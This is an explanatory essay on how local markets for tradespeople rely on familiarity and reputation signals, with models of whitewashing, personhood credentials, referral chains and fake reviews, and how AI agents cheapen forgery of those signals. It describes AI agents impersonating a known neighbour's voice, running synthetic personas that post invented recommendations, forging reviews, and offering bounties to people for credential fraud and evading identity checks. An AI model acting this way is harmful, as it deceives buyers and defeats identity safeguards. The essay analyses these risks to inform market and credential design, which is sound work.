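# Local reputation markets when AI agents can imitate familiarity

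## How people choose a local tradesperson, and which signals they trust

In a local reputation market, buyers in one area choose service providers by what they know or hear about them. Plumbers, electricians, mechanics and carers find much of their work this way. Their customers depend on trust signals, which are anything a buyer takes as evidence that a seller is competent and honest. Many of these are familiarity signals, such as a known voice, a remembered detail, a neighbour's recommendation or a local address, which suggest an existing tie. Faking these signals used to take a lot of work. AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks such as writing, calling or comparing with little supervision, can now produce convincing copies easily, and that may change how far buyers can rely on the real signals.

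Consider a household whose kitchen circuit cuts out every few evenings. Nobody there understands wiring. They first think of the electrician who worked on their previous flat, but he has retired. A neighbour two doors down names an electrician she hired in the spring. They look him up, find two others in the same search, and read the reviews of all three. One of the others has an address ten minutes away, and they have seen his van. They hire the neighbour's electrician, whose quote is in the middle. He spends an hour at the fuse board and tells them the whole board needs replacing. He replaces it and sends the bill, and the kitchen circuit now works.

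They still do not know whether they chose well.

### Why the bill does not settle the matter

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Many repairs are credence services, because the customer remains unsure whether the work was done well or was needed at all.

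The electrician's visit has features of all three. The household could compare quotes before hiring anyone, and has since learned by experience that the kitchen circuit stays on. But it cannot tell whether a single new breaker would have been enough, or whether the connections behind the new cover are sound, because the electrician who diagnosed the fault also sold the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that after the repair and payment, customers still worry that they may have paid for work that was unnecessary or never done.

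Past customers can report only on the parts of the job they could see, so a customer who bought an unnecessary fuse board from a punctual and courteous electrician will sincerely give him five stars. For the parts customers can't see, a household has to judge the electrician's character, and it uses familiarity signals to do so.

### Four signals and what it takes to forge them

If the old electrician had still been working, the household would have rung him without comparing anyone. Personal recognition is a signal that buyers produce for themselves from past dealings. They remember the tradesperson's face, his voice and how he behaved when something went wrong. An honest seller can earn this recognition only through years of decent work in one place. A forger would have to copy the voice or face and also know enough about the earlier dealings to get through a short conversation.

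A third party who gives a referral risks a little of her own standing. The seller earns it through good work, and often through favours to the people who recommend him. Granovetter (2005), in *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes*, explains why a neighbour's word counts for more than the same word from a stranger. When information is subtle and hard to verify, people disbelieve impersonal sources and turn to those they know. Praise and blame also weigh more when they come from acquaintances, and bad conduct is harder to hide in a close-knit neighbourhood. Whether the threat of lost referrals keeps an electrician honest depends on how much future work he expects to lose. Granovetter adds that acquaintances are often better sources than close friends when someone needs a scarce service, because they know people the friends do not. This helps a forger, who can use a plausible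 name from the next street instead of impersonating a close relative.

Platforms collect and average reviews from past customers. An honest seller earns reviews one job at a time and usually has to ask for them. A forger needs accounts, text and a believable spread of dates, but no relationship with the reader. *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) gives some idea of what the text must look like. It reports a survey of 1,002 American adults by BrightLocal, which sells review services to local businesses and so has an interest in reviews being important. In the survey, 56% of respondents look for a review that other reviews support, 44% for one from the past month, 36% for good spelling and grammar, and 35% for a named reviewer. A text generator can supply all of these in quantity. Only 27% cared whether the reviewer had also reviewed other businesses, which is harder to fake.

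Sellers create the signs of their own local presence, such as premises, a van that people see in the area, a phone number with the right area code, and knowledge of which streets still have the old wiring. An honest firm has to spend money on rent and take time to build these up. A household that looks only online, though, sees just an address on a map, a phone number and a paragraph naming the right streets, which a forger can supply without having a van.

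### What buyers go by

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on how customers weigh these signals against each other. It analysed over a million requests on an American platform where customers post home-improvement jobs and professionals reply with quotes. With each quote, customers saw the price, the professional's average rating and number of reviews, and sometimes a badge showing that the platform had verified an occupational licence.

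The platform typically took about six days to check a professional's proof of licence, and the length of the wait was as good as random. The researchers could therefore isolate the badge's effect by comparing bids from shortly before it appeared with bids from shortly after. The chance of being hired did not change detectably, though this comparison cannot exclude an effect of around one percentage point. The same method showed that a professional's first review, usually a five-star one, raised the chance of being hired by 2.8 percentage points, on a platform where about 7% of bids led to a recorded hire. When the researchers kept only the jobs where the customer had logged the hire, and timed them from the customer's first message, the increase was about ten points, from a higher base. By their highest estimate, the badge was worth as much as a price cut from $200 to $197, or an extra 0.06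 of a star in the professional's rating.

Farronato and colleagues surveyed 5,219 people who had bought a home service within the past year. Fewer than 1% gave licensing among their top three reasons for hiring someone, perhaps because customers assume that everybody has a licence. Half used the word "price", while "review", "recommend" and "friend" each appeared in about one answer in eight. Although 61% knew that their provider had a licence, about half of that group found out only when they signed the contract, and 37% of all respondents were unsure whether the law required one.

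Licences are also hard to use as a check. Farronato and colleagues collected public profiles from the platform in 2018 and report in their online appendix that 23% of 2,211 electrical professionals mentioned a licence, while 12% had one that the platform had verified. The researchers had difficulty confirming the mentioned licences on state board websites because names did not match, licences had expired, or the person held a different type from the one they were looking for. A household looking for an electrician is unlikely to do better. The published version of the paper (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) adds some evidence that buyers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If that holds generally, some buyers who lose faith in reviews could return to relying on licences, but this is a guess because nobody in the study lost faith in reviews.

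The platform data also reveal little about qualities that customers cannot judge for themselves, which weakens the case they offer against licensing. Farronato and colleagues found that stricter state licensing went with higher prices and no improvement in ratings or in customers' return to the platform, but they caution that these measures are unlikely to pick up dangers a customer cannot observe. A badly seated wire inside a wall, for example, does not lower anyone's rating until much later, if ever.

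Most people do not begin on a platform. In the same survey, 53% had found their professional by word of mouth through a friend, 25% through Google or Yelp, and 16% through a platform of the kind under study. This fits older findings. Paul DiMaggio and Hugh Louch (1998) used the 1996 General Social Survey of American adults to study when people buy through social ties. According to Granovetter's summary of their results, between a quarter and a half of purchases that are difficult to assess, such as used cars, legal advice and home repairs, went through personal networks, and buyers reported greater satisfaction with purchases made this way. Buyers also believed that sellers they knew gave them better prices, but the survey did not collect prices to test this.

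Volvovsky (2020) argues in *Revisiting Economic Action and Social Structure* that whether friends' recommendations still matter now that review sites exist depends on the kind of exchange. A stranger's rating is informative to the extent that the stranger judged by standards the reader shares. Everyone agrees that the seller of a used car should disclose its faults, so the pooled opinion of hundreds of strangers is more useful than that of three friends. DiMaggio and Louch found that people were twice as likely to buy a used car from a contact as from a stranger, but Volvovsky doubts that this would hold today. When nobody can specify in advance what good conduct will require, people's standards differ, but they differ less among people who know each other, so friends' recommendations remain valuable.

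The argument is theoretical, with no new data, and its main examples come from business, such as research alliances and supply chains. Applied to the home, it would put replacing a socket near the standardised end and the daily care of an elderly parent near the other. But the argument has a gap for credence services. Although everyone agrees that an electrician should not sell customers a fuse board they do not need, customers cannot tell when this has happened, and pooling their opinions does not help much. Ratings can therefore be weak evidence even where standards are universal. A friend's opinion has the same weakness unless the friend knows the electrician in some other way or knows wiring.

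An experiment in a marketplace for goods gives some support to the idea that social ties can replace ratings. Holtz, Dow and Aral, in *Can Social Networks Substitute for Reputation Systems?*, studied a local marketplace inside a large social network, where people traded under their real accounts. Between December 2017 and February 2018, the company introduced ratings in 25 randomly chosen states, ahead of the other 24. The researchers found no detectable overall effect on visits, listings, conversations or reports of bad behaviour, but this may be because the ratings appeared only on phones and may not have been prominent enough there. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, which the company ran in January 2018, shoppers who saw social information about a seller were more likely to contact that seller than shoppers who saw other information or only the basics. That social information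 was a few lines on a profile page, which are much easier to fake than an actual acquaintance.

People seem to be reading reviews of local businesses more but trusting them less. In the BrightLocal survey, 97% of respondents read such reviews and 41% always do, up from 29% a year earlier. But only 49% trust reviews as much as personal recommendations, well below the 76% that Volvovsky cited in 2020. According to Murphy, the share using ChatGPT and similar AI tools for local recommendations rose from 6% to 45% in a year. With such a large jump in a panel of a thousand people, the exact figure is somewhat doubtful, though the direction is less so. The rise matters because a household that asks such a tool may never look at the reviews behind the answer. Review sites now also place AI summaries above their reviews. Murphy points out that these summaries can obscure dates and photographs, which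 makes fakes harder to spot, and 23% of respondents would be content to read the summary alone.

### Imitated familiarity

Imitated familiarity means giving a signal of familiarity without having the tie it suggests. It takes three forms, and the buyer has different things to check in each.

One way an AI agent can imitate familiarity is to pose as someone the buyer knows. A household might get a call in the voice of their old electrician, who says he is back from retirement and offers to look at the kitchen, or in the voice of a neighbour recommending a cousin. This exploits personal recognition, but the real person can deny making the call, so ringing back on the old number is often enough to expose it.

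A forger can also invent a neighbour or past customer. This synthetic persona has a name, a history and a manner of speech, and is operated by software, but readers take her to be real. She posts in the neighbourhood group that a certain firm sorted out her fuse board in an afternoon, and perhaps leaves a review as well. No real person can come forward to deny having said it. To detect the forgery, the household would have to find out that nobody on her supposed street has ever met her, and people rarely make such enquiries about someone who is only passing on a tip.

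The remaining form of imitation is showing personal attention that no person gave. Suppose a real, competent electrician sends a message a year after the job, asking whether the hall light still flickers and how the daughter's exams went, and an AI agent wrote it from the customer file. Every statement in it may be true, but nobody remembered the light or the exams. The household takes remembering as a sign of care because it used to require some care. Economists would call it a costly signal, which is informative because good sellers can produce it more easily than bad ones. Customers do respond to this kind of attention. Murphy reports that 80% are likely to use a business that answers all its reviews, while generic replies put off 50%. She advises businesses to answer every review, if need be with AI-assisted replies tailored to "feel genuine and unique". Ringing back doesn't help the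 household here, since the electrician will truthfully confirm that the message came from him.

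## Theory of repeat custom and referral when new identities are cheap

An electrician who sells a household a fuse board it does not need makes money today and puts his later jobs at risk. Economists model his choice by comparing the two amounts. Suppose honest work earns him a profit of π in every period, and one act of cheating would bring in an extra g. Suppose also that he values a profit one period from now at only δ times the same profit today, where δ is below 1, because he is impatient or may leave the trade. If cheating loses him all his later custom, it costs him δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ). Honesty therefore pays if

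g ≤ δπ/(1−δ).

With π = 100 and δ = 0.9, future custom is worth 900 to the seller, so he will turn down a chance to gain 600 by cheating.

This assumes that customers notice the cheating. If they discover only a fraction q of it, he expects to lose q × 900, so the 600 is worth taking once q falls below two thirds. For a credence service, q may be close to zero, so repeat custom was never much of a safeguard against unnecessary fuse boards. It works better against faults customers can see, such as missed appointments, bills above the quote and lights that fail within a week.

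### Coming back under a new name

The electrician may not have to give up all his later custom. He can close the firm with the bad record and open another, which economists call whitewashing. The new name costs him F, for registration, a website and fresh lettering on the van. Customers who have never heard of the firm then make him pay newcomer dues, a period of worse treatment before they trust him. If he earns no profit for D periods and his normal profit after that, cheating costs him only F plus the profits of those D periods, and honesty pays if

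g ≤ F + πδ(1−δ^D)/(1−δ).

The table keeps π = 100, δ = 0.9 and g = 600, and assumes a new name is free (F = 0). An established seller who stays honest forever has a business worth 1,000, counting the current period.

| Periods of dues | Loss from cheating once and returning | Value of cheating at every opportunity | Value of an honest newcomer's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 244 | 2,035 | 729 |
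| 6 | 422 | 1,342 | 531 |
| 10 | 586 | 1,020 | 349 |
| 11 | 618 | 976 | 314 |

Eleven periods of dues are just enough to deter a seller from cheating and starting again under a new name. With three, he gains 600 by cheating, loses about 244, and can cheat again as soon as customers trust the new name. A seller who does this repeatedly earns about twice as much as an honest one.

The dues have no fixed length and end when buyers take the seller for an established local firm, so an AI agent that forges familiarity signals for a month-old firm shortens their length, D. The fall from eleven periods to three is an assumption for the example, and nothing here measures how far imitation shortens dues in a real trade.

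There is good evidence from before AI agents that local tradespeople whitewash, or change their names to escape a bad reputation. In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2011) found that a residential plumbing firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the mean was 133.2% more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close, as the condition would predict if a long record brings in more custom. Firms that had spent more on things like advertising tended to change their names rather than leave the trade. Firms in small markets valued their reputations more than other firms did, possibly because customers in a small town recognise the plumber even under a new business name.

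### Why honest newcomers pay too

The last column of the table shows how the dues affect an honest electrician starting a business. If he must go eleven periods without profit, a business worth 1,000 to an established seller is worth 314 to him. If his tools and training cost more than that, he won't start. If buyers trusted every new firm until it did something wrong, that would be kinder and would bring more sellers into the market.

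*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines whether a market can work when people can change their names for free. In each period of its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each member of a pair either cooperates with the other or betrays them. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two betrayers get nothing. Someone who betrays a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrive. Everyone can look up what each name has done in the past, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a genuine newcomer.

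With permanent names, players could welcome newcomers and punish only those who had just cheated, and almost everyone would cooperate. When names are free, cheats can escape that punishment by taking new ones. If nobody ever made a mistake, players could still deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single betrayal by anyone. But people do make mistakes, and a few enjoy causing trouble, so Friedman and Resnick gave each player a small chance of doing the opposite of what he intended. In a large population, this happens to somebody in almost every period, so the threat is soon carried out and all cooperation ends.

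A system of dues still works despite these accidents. An established player sometimes betrays a newcomer, who accepts it and counts as established from the next period. A cheat who changes his name has to go through this again, which removes his gain. If a share α of the players leaves each period, the population gets 1 − α/(2−α) of what full cooperation would bring. When α is 10%, that is about 95%, and established players need to exact dues in about 58% of periods. The missing 5% falls heavily on newcomers. A newcomer can expect to earn slightly less than nothing in his first period, and when he later takes dues from others, he recovers only about half of what he lost.

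Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers give up value to established players, provided the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and turnover is below 30% a period. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that they would not want to start over under a new identity. Moving value from newcomers to established players is the least wasteful way to create this gap, because established players gain at least part of what newcomers lose. More complex schemes, such as punishing newcomers only after a period in which someone has cheated, hardly help, because in a large population someone cheats in most periods. The proof also implies that limiting newcomers to small, low-stakes dealings wastes more value than having them hand some over. For example, a new electrician would waste less value by charging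 low prices than by doing only minor jobs for a year.

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), found a similar result in a model where higher-earning strategies spread through the population. Players who share information about each other's past can withstand whitewashers only if they cooperate with strangers less than half the time. Even this restraint may not be enough, and it lowers everyone's welfare once the whitewashers have gone.

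Both results concern names without a history. Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record is complete and true, and they set aside whether players report honestly. In their model, a cheat can erase his record but can't fake a good one. A seller who can do both avoids the dues that newcomers owe, so the arrangement their theorem shows to be the best available no longer deters him from cheating.

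### When a good name is worth stealing

So far we have assumed that g is the same however well known the seller is. But a good name also attracts bigger jobs and deposits. A kitchen fitter with a long waiting list may be holding money from thirty households, and could disappear with all of it.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this possibility. Its main example is an AI agent that sells services on a blockchain under an identity that may not be traceable to anyone a court could reach. The agent's reputation combines the quality of its ratings with the length of the record behind them, and determines how much business customers entrust to it. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put into quality, or it can take a share of everything customers have entrusted to it and carry on with a damaged or new reputation.

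Gatta and colleagues' main result follows from the condition for honesty above. Let v be the volume of business, f the honest fee per unit, and θ the share a cheat can take. Then π is fv, and the extra gain from cheating is (θ−f)v. When these go into the condition, v cancels out and leaves θ ≤ f/(1−δ). They show that when ratings change slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating less attractive if θ is below f/(1−δ) and more attractive if θ is above it, because above that level the amount the agent can steal grows faster than the income it would give up.

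In the numerical baseline, a cheat can take 70% of the business and the honest fee, f, is 6%. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the present value of future fees, f/(1−δ), is 0.6. This is less than the 0.7 a cheat can take, so a stronger reputation makes cheating more tempting. Restarting has a fixed cost, which matters more to a small agent than to a large one. In the limiting case where ratings do not move at all, the formula implies that the agent stays honest below about 45% of the largest possible volume and cheats above it. With δ = 0.95, f/(1−δ) rises to 1.2, which is more than anyone could steal, and reputation again discourages cheating. The result therefore depends on how much the seller cares about the future, and an operator who runs hundreds of disposable agents might care very little about the future of any one of them.

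In the model, an agent that cheats and keeps its old identity adds one bad rating to a long good record, and it loses little if ratings move slowly. It loses much more if it has to start again with no record. In the numerical solutions, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when it forced the agent to start afresh. A platform therefore deters a dishonest plumber more by removing his profile than by leaving one angry review among five hundred good ones, even if he can open a new profile the same afternoon.

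A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats also helps. In the baseline with δ = 0.9, if tying up money costs the agent 3% a period, a deposit worth 20% of the business is enough for reputation to deter cheating again. But deposits make honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues find that honest agents respond by putting less effort into quality. If tying up the money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business, though in the limiting case it never makes a previously honest agent cheat.

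The model contains no market data, and it assumes that customers all behave alike and give accurate ratings. Gatta and colleagues leave out the use of many identities at once to manipulate ratings, which they mention as a natural extension. The simple rule depends on ratings that change slowly. In their numerical solutions, it began to fail in parts of the model as ratings responded faster to recent work. Most local jobs also offer less to steal than 70% of everything in hand. A plumber paid on completion, for example, holds no customer's money. The result therefore applies best to trades that collect large deposits.

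### Identifiers that nobody can replace

One remedy is to charge an entry fee for each new name, which raises F. In the example with three periods of dues, a fee of about 356 would restore honesty without lengthening the dues. Friedman and Resnick point out that sellers differ in how much a given sum matters to them. A fee large enough to deter a wealthy cheat will keep out poor but honest newcomers.

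"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors a name that its owner can never replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each field of activity, such as one auction site or a group of them. Players trust newcomers who use such an identifier and refuse to cooperate with anyone who uses an ordinary name. Honest people then choose the permanent identifier because it shows that they have given up the chance to start again. Newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment before others trust them, and cooperation returns to nearly its full level.

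An intermediary can limit each person to one pseudonym without learning which pseudonym is whose. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by analogy with an envelope. Someone writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which she then takes out and uses.

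Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, developed this idea as a response to AI. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that its holder is a real person who has not already had one from the same issuer. The issuer, perhaps a government, checks this once, using partly offline evidence such as a passport or an appearance in person. The holder can then prove to any website that she has a valid credential without showing it, and each website sees a different pseudonym. Neither the websites nor the issuer can use the credential to link her activity across sites, even if they pool their records.

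A local services platform could use these credentials against whitewashing, because a seller it has banned cannot sign up again with the same credential. They would also limit Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities to distort a reputation system, because a forger who wanted a thousand reviewers would need a thousand people's credentials. But a credential doesn't show that its holder can wire a house, lives nearby or has met any of the people she recommends.

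The proposal assumes that AI cannot pass for a person offline and cannot break the best cryptography. The second assumption was true in 2024 but may not hold later, so a long-lasting system would need to be able to change its cryptography.

Holders may rent out their credentials. If a credential can open any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand the account to a bot. They propose that websites limit the accounts per credential and that issuers recheck holders from time to time. With a limit of one account, a person who hands hers to a bot supplies one false identity instead of thousands. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which describes a newer system of this kind, concedes that its design puts a price on renting but does not prevent it. It cites Mehta's work on a marketplace where AI agents offer bounties to human workers. The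 median bounty is 25 dollars, and the tasks include credential fraud and getting past identity checks. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that AIs may also try to acquire "authenticity" from the most vulnerable people.

If nobody can replace a credential, F in the condition for honesty becomes the price of using somebody else's. If the amounts in the example were dollars and that price were 25, a cheat facing three periods of dues would lose 269 and gain 600. A bounty for one task is probably a poor guide to the price of an identity that a tradesperson would use for years, but the comparison shows that the rental price matters as much as the cryptography.

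Credentials also give power to whoever issues them. A single issuer could shut a person out of every service that requires one, and in the system that *Clear Human Web* describes, a state can stop a person's supply of tokens by revoking her digital identity. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several competing issuers, which protects users but also gives each person several identities. In the example with three periods of dues, a seller with three credentials would do best to cheat under two of them and then work honestly under the last, because he would lose all 900 of his later custom if he lost that one. Unlinkable pseudonyms have a similar side effect, since a plumber banned from one platform arrives at the next with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick had already seen that an identifier covering a wider field makes its holder more accountable but gives her less privacy.

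Some honest people would have no credential. According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people have no official identification. If other honest sellers all show a credential, buyers will suspect anyone who doesn't. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can offer other ways to qualify and that websites can keep credentials optional for basic services. They add that going without credentials may also exclude people, because buyers who cannot tell people from AI may come to distrust all strangers online. These points partly answer the objection, but making credentials optional does little for a cleaner without one if customers treat its absence as a warning.

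### A recommendation as a pledge

People who know a seller's face still recognize the seller under a new name, which gives referral an advantage over ratings attached to a name. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) shows how to calculate how much trust referral can support.

In this model, people lend to each other without courts to enforce repayment. Each relationship in a network has a value, which may come from friendship or from expected future dealings. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend loses the friendship, so its value serves as collateral. If the borrower and the lender do not know each other but have a friend in common, the friend can vouch for the borrower by promising to compensate the lender if the borrower defaults. The borrower will pay the friend only up to the value of their relationship, and the friend will pass the money on only up to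 the value of her relationship with the lender. The loan can therefore be no larger than the smaller of these two values.

When several chains of relationships connect a lender to a borrower, the most the lender can safely entrust to the borrower equals the maximum flow between them. This is the most water that could pass through the network if each relationship were a pipe whose capacity was the relationship's value. If ten people recommend an electrician but the buyer is connected to them only through one colleague, their recommendations together count for no more than the buyer's link to that colleague.

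In the example of the household with the faulty circuit, the electrician's temptation to cheat can be treated as the amount the household entrusts to him. The household trusts its neighbour for 500 and a colleague for 400. The neighbour will vouch for the electrician up to 300 and the colleague up to 200. The chain through the neighbour therefore carries 300 and the one through the colleague 200, so the household can trust him for 500. That alone would not stop him from cheating for a gain of 600. But if he would also lose 244 by starting again under a new name, and this is separate from what he would lose with his friends, his total loss is 744 and he stays honest.

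Suppose the electrician then invents a thousand satisfied customers who all vouch for him without limit. The household has no tie to any of them, so the only links connecting the electrician and his supporters to everyone else are the original ones of 300 and 200, and the household's trust in him remains 500. Karlan and colleagues discuss a small version of this case, in which a borrower offers as security the anger his cousin would feel if he defaulted. The lender should ignore the offer, because the borrower and his cousin can keep the asset and split the proceeds. Some designers of payment-based ratings for software agents also use maximum flow because it resists invented supporters.

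Impersonation gets around the rule, so a forger gains more by successfully imitating one friend than by inventing any number of strangers. A caller who recommends an unknown electrician in the neighbour's voice exploits a real link, worth 500 to the household. Because the caller can claim that the neighbour vouches for the electrician without reserve, the household will believe it can trust him for up to 500, the full value of that link. In fact the electrician has no relationship with the neighbour and loses nothing by cheating.

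A synthetic persona that befriends the household over several months is harder to fit into the model, because Karlan and colleagues assume that both sides of a relationship value it equally and that everyone knows its value. The household may come to value the persona's company, but the operator loses nothing when the friendship ends, so the link can carry no real trust. Maximum flow protects buyers only if they know which of their links are real, and the household cannot tell.

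People who recommend sellers can also take bribes. Karlan and colleagues consider a poor job candidate who may pay his contacts, in money or favours, to praise him. The employer can believe the praise only if the contacts would lose more by damaging their relationship with the employer than the candidate could afford to pay them. If an incompetent electrician stood to gain 600 from being hired, he could profitably bribe the colleague, who risks only 400 with the household, but not both the colleague and the neighbour, who together risk 900. This qualifies Granovetter's point that acquaintances are often the better source for a scarce service. An acquaintance has less to lose than a close friend by recommending a bad electrician, so her word is enough for a small job but may not be for a large one.

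The evidence for the model comes from informal loans. Karlan and colleagues used a survey of 299 households in two poor communities in Lima, where 46% of households had recently borrowed from people they knew. Adding a link from the top third by time spent together was associated with a 2.7-fold increase in the probability of borrowing. Indirect chains were associated with borrowing about as strongly as direct ties, and the strength of a chain depended on its weakest link. That pattern is hard to explain if people lend out of kindness or because friends pass on information. The data are correlations, though, and everyone can see whether a borrower has repaid a loan, whereas a neighbour who recommends a cheat for a credence service may never find out, even if she has a great deal to lose.

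## Theory of reviews and personal messages when forgeries are cheap

A household with no friend to vouch for an electrician has to go by what it can read, which usually means other customers' reviews and the electrician's own messages. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence set out when buyers can learn something from a signal that any seller is free to send. Let b be what a seller gains if buyers take him for a good one, and let c_good and c_bad be what the signal costs a good seller and a bad one. Buyers can rely on the signal if

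c_good ≤ b < c_bad.

A good seller then gains by sending it and a bad seller would lose, so only good sellers send it.

Suppose a household would pay 400 for a repair by a good electrician and 200 for one by a bad electrician, so b is 200. Each electrician can send a personal letter with his quote, explaining what is wrong in this house. A good electrician understands the fault, so each correct detail takes him time worth 20. A bad one has to look everything up, so each detail takes him time worth 50. A letter with five correct details takes the good electrician time worth 100 and the bad one time worth 250. Only the good one writes it, because b is more than 100 but less than 250.

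If both electricians have an AI agent that drafts the letter from a few photographs, they only have to check it. Each detail then costs the good electrician 4 and the bad one 5, so the letter costs them 20 and 25. Both amounts are far below 200, so both electricians send the letter. This is pooling, and the household learns nothing from the letter.

The household might then pay an average price. If half of all electricians are good, a repair by an unknown one is worth 300, so the good electrician loses 100 and the bad one gains 100. If good electricians cannot cover their costs at 300, some will give up this kind of work, and the average will fall. The household could also ignore the letter and judge by other things it can observe, as employers do in the *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) scenario where job applicants can tailor proposals for free. Or it could ask for a signal that is harder to fake.

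It could also ask for a longer letter. At 41 details, the good electrician pays 164 and the bad one 205, so the condition holds again. But the good electrician now spends 164 to prove what he used to prove for 100, although every detail has become cheaper. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that this can happen whenever AI saves weaker senders more effort than stronger ones. Buyers can still tell the two apart, but the market may be worse off than without AI. The result also depends on who sells the AI tools. If several firms offer the same tool and compete on price, signals fully reveal ability, while a single firm may earn more from pooling, where its customers are the weaker senders.

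All this depends on the difference between 4 and 5. Vaccari assumes that stronger senders always need less effort to check and edit what the AI has written. If the agent also did the checking, both electricians would need the same effort, and no letter, however long, would distinguish the stronger one from the weaker one.

Vaccari's senders can also offer what he calls a hard signal, such as a supervised work trial, where stronger senders have a larger advantage than in writing. In his model, complete pooling survives only when senders have already supplied as much hard evidence as buyers can handle. A household can handle very little, since few people would supervise trials by three electricians before replacing a fuse board. A trial is also better at showing skill than honesty.

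### What one five-star review is worth

Suppose again that half of all electricians are good. Genuine customers give five stars to good ones 90% of the time and to bad ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an electrician with a single five-star review is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

The review has raised the household's belief from 50% to 75%. The table shows what happens when forgers add five-star reviews and the household knows how many they add.

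| Who forges, and what share of their reviews | Five-star share, good sellers | Five-star share, bad sellers | Belief after five stars | Belief after a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| All sellers, half | 95% | 65% | 59% | 12.5% |
| Only bad sellers, half | 90% | 65% | 58% | 22% |
| Only bad sellers, about 86% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Only good sellers, half | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

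When all sellers forge half their reviews, five-star ratings lose most of their value as evidence. Lower ratings become half as common but remain equally strong evidence against a seller, because forgers write only praise. When only bad sellers forge, their ratings match those of good sellers once about 86% of their reviews are forged, and the household then learns nothing from either five-star or lower ratings. Above that share, a five-star rating is evidence against the seller.

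In the last row, forgery makes reviews slightly more informative. This is odd but possible. Much of the theory of fake reviews depends on whether good or bad sellers have more reason to forge.

### Which sellers forge most

In August 1999, posts recommending a new singer, Christina Aguilera, began to appear on Britney Spears message boards. Employees of a promotional firm wrote many of them in the style of fans. In *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, Mayzlin (2006) asks whether readers who know about such campaigns should still listen to recommendations. In her model, two sellers charge the same price and one is better. Informed customers post a fixed number of truthful messages in favour of the better seller, and each seller can add anonymous praise of itself, at a cost that rises with every message. The buyer reads one message at random and cannot see who wrote it.

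Suppose 60 truthful messages favour the better seller, a sale is worth 1,600, and posting N messages costs N²/2. Under Mayzlin's formulas, the better seller posts 4 messages and the worse one posts 16. The worse seller forges more because the better one already has 60 truthful messages, so another would add little to its share. Even so, 64 of the 80 messages favour the better seller, so a buyer who reads one message and follows it chooses correctly 80% of the time.

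If posting becomes a hundred times cheaper, the same formulas give 172 forged messages for the better seller and 199 for the worse one, and the buyer is right only 54% of the time. Without any truthful messages, the buyer would do no better than chance. Mayzlin also shows that buyers follow a message only if it is more reliable than what they already believe, so a household leaning 60 to 40 towards one electrician would ignore messages that are right 54% of the time. In 2006, it seemed safe to assume that posting had a cost, because promoters had to join a community and talk to its members in their own words, which, according to Mayzlin, "rules out automated promotion".

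The more general rule in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) is that forgery makes a forum more informative if better sellers forge more than worse ones, and less informative if they forge less. Better sellers forge more when they gain more than worse sellers from an extra forged message, after subtracting its cost.

Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, build a market in which this is so. A seller's rating R is the sum of his true quality θ, his forging F and random noise ε. In equilibrium, forging rises with quality, F = αθ + γ, which gives

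R = (1+α)θ + γ + ε.

Buyers who know α and γ can subtract the average amount of forging from a rating. Differences in quality are then 1+α times as large as they would be without forging, while the noise is the same. With α = 0.5, sellers who differ by one star in quality differ by one and a half stars in their expected ratings. α is positive because a better reputation lets a seller both charge more and sell more, so a seller whose reputation would already be good gains the most from improving it further.

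The disagreement with Mayzlin comes largely from her assumption that all sellers charge the same price, which leaves a good seller with plenty of genuine praise little to gain from forging more. Her model seems closer to a sole trader who is booked until spring and does not raise his rates, while the other suits a firm that can hire more electricians. Both models assume that genuine opinions follow quality, which may not be true for credence services.

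Yasui and Yoshimoto also find that cheaper forging increases α. Taken literally, this means that ratings become more informative as forging gets cheaper, as long as it costs something. But ratings in their model have no upper limit. On a five-star scale, a good electrician cannot be rated higher than a bad one once both have five stars.

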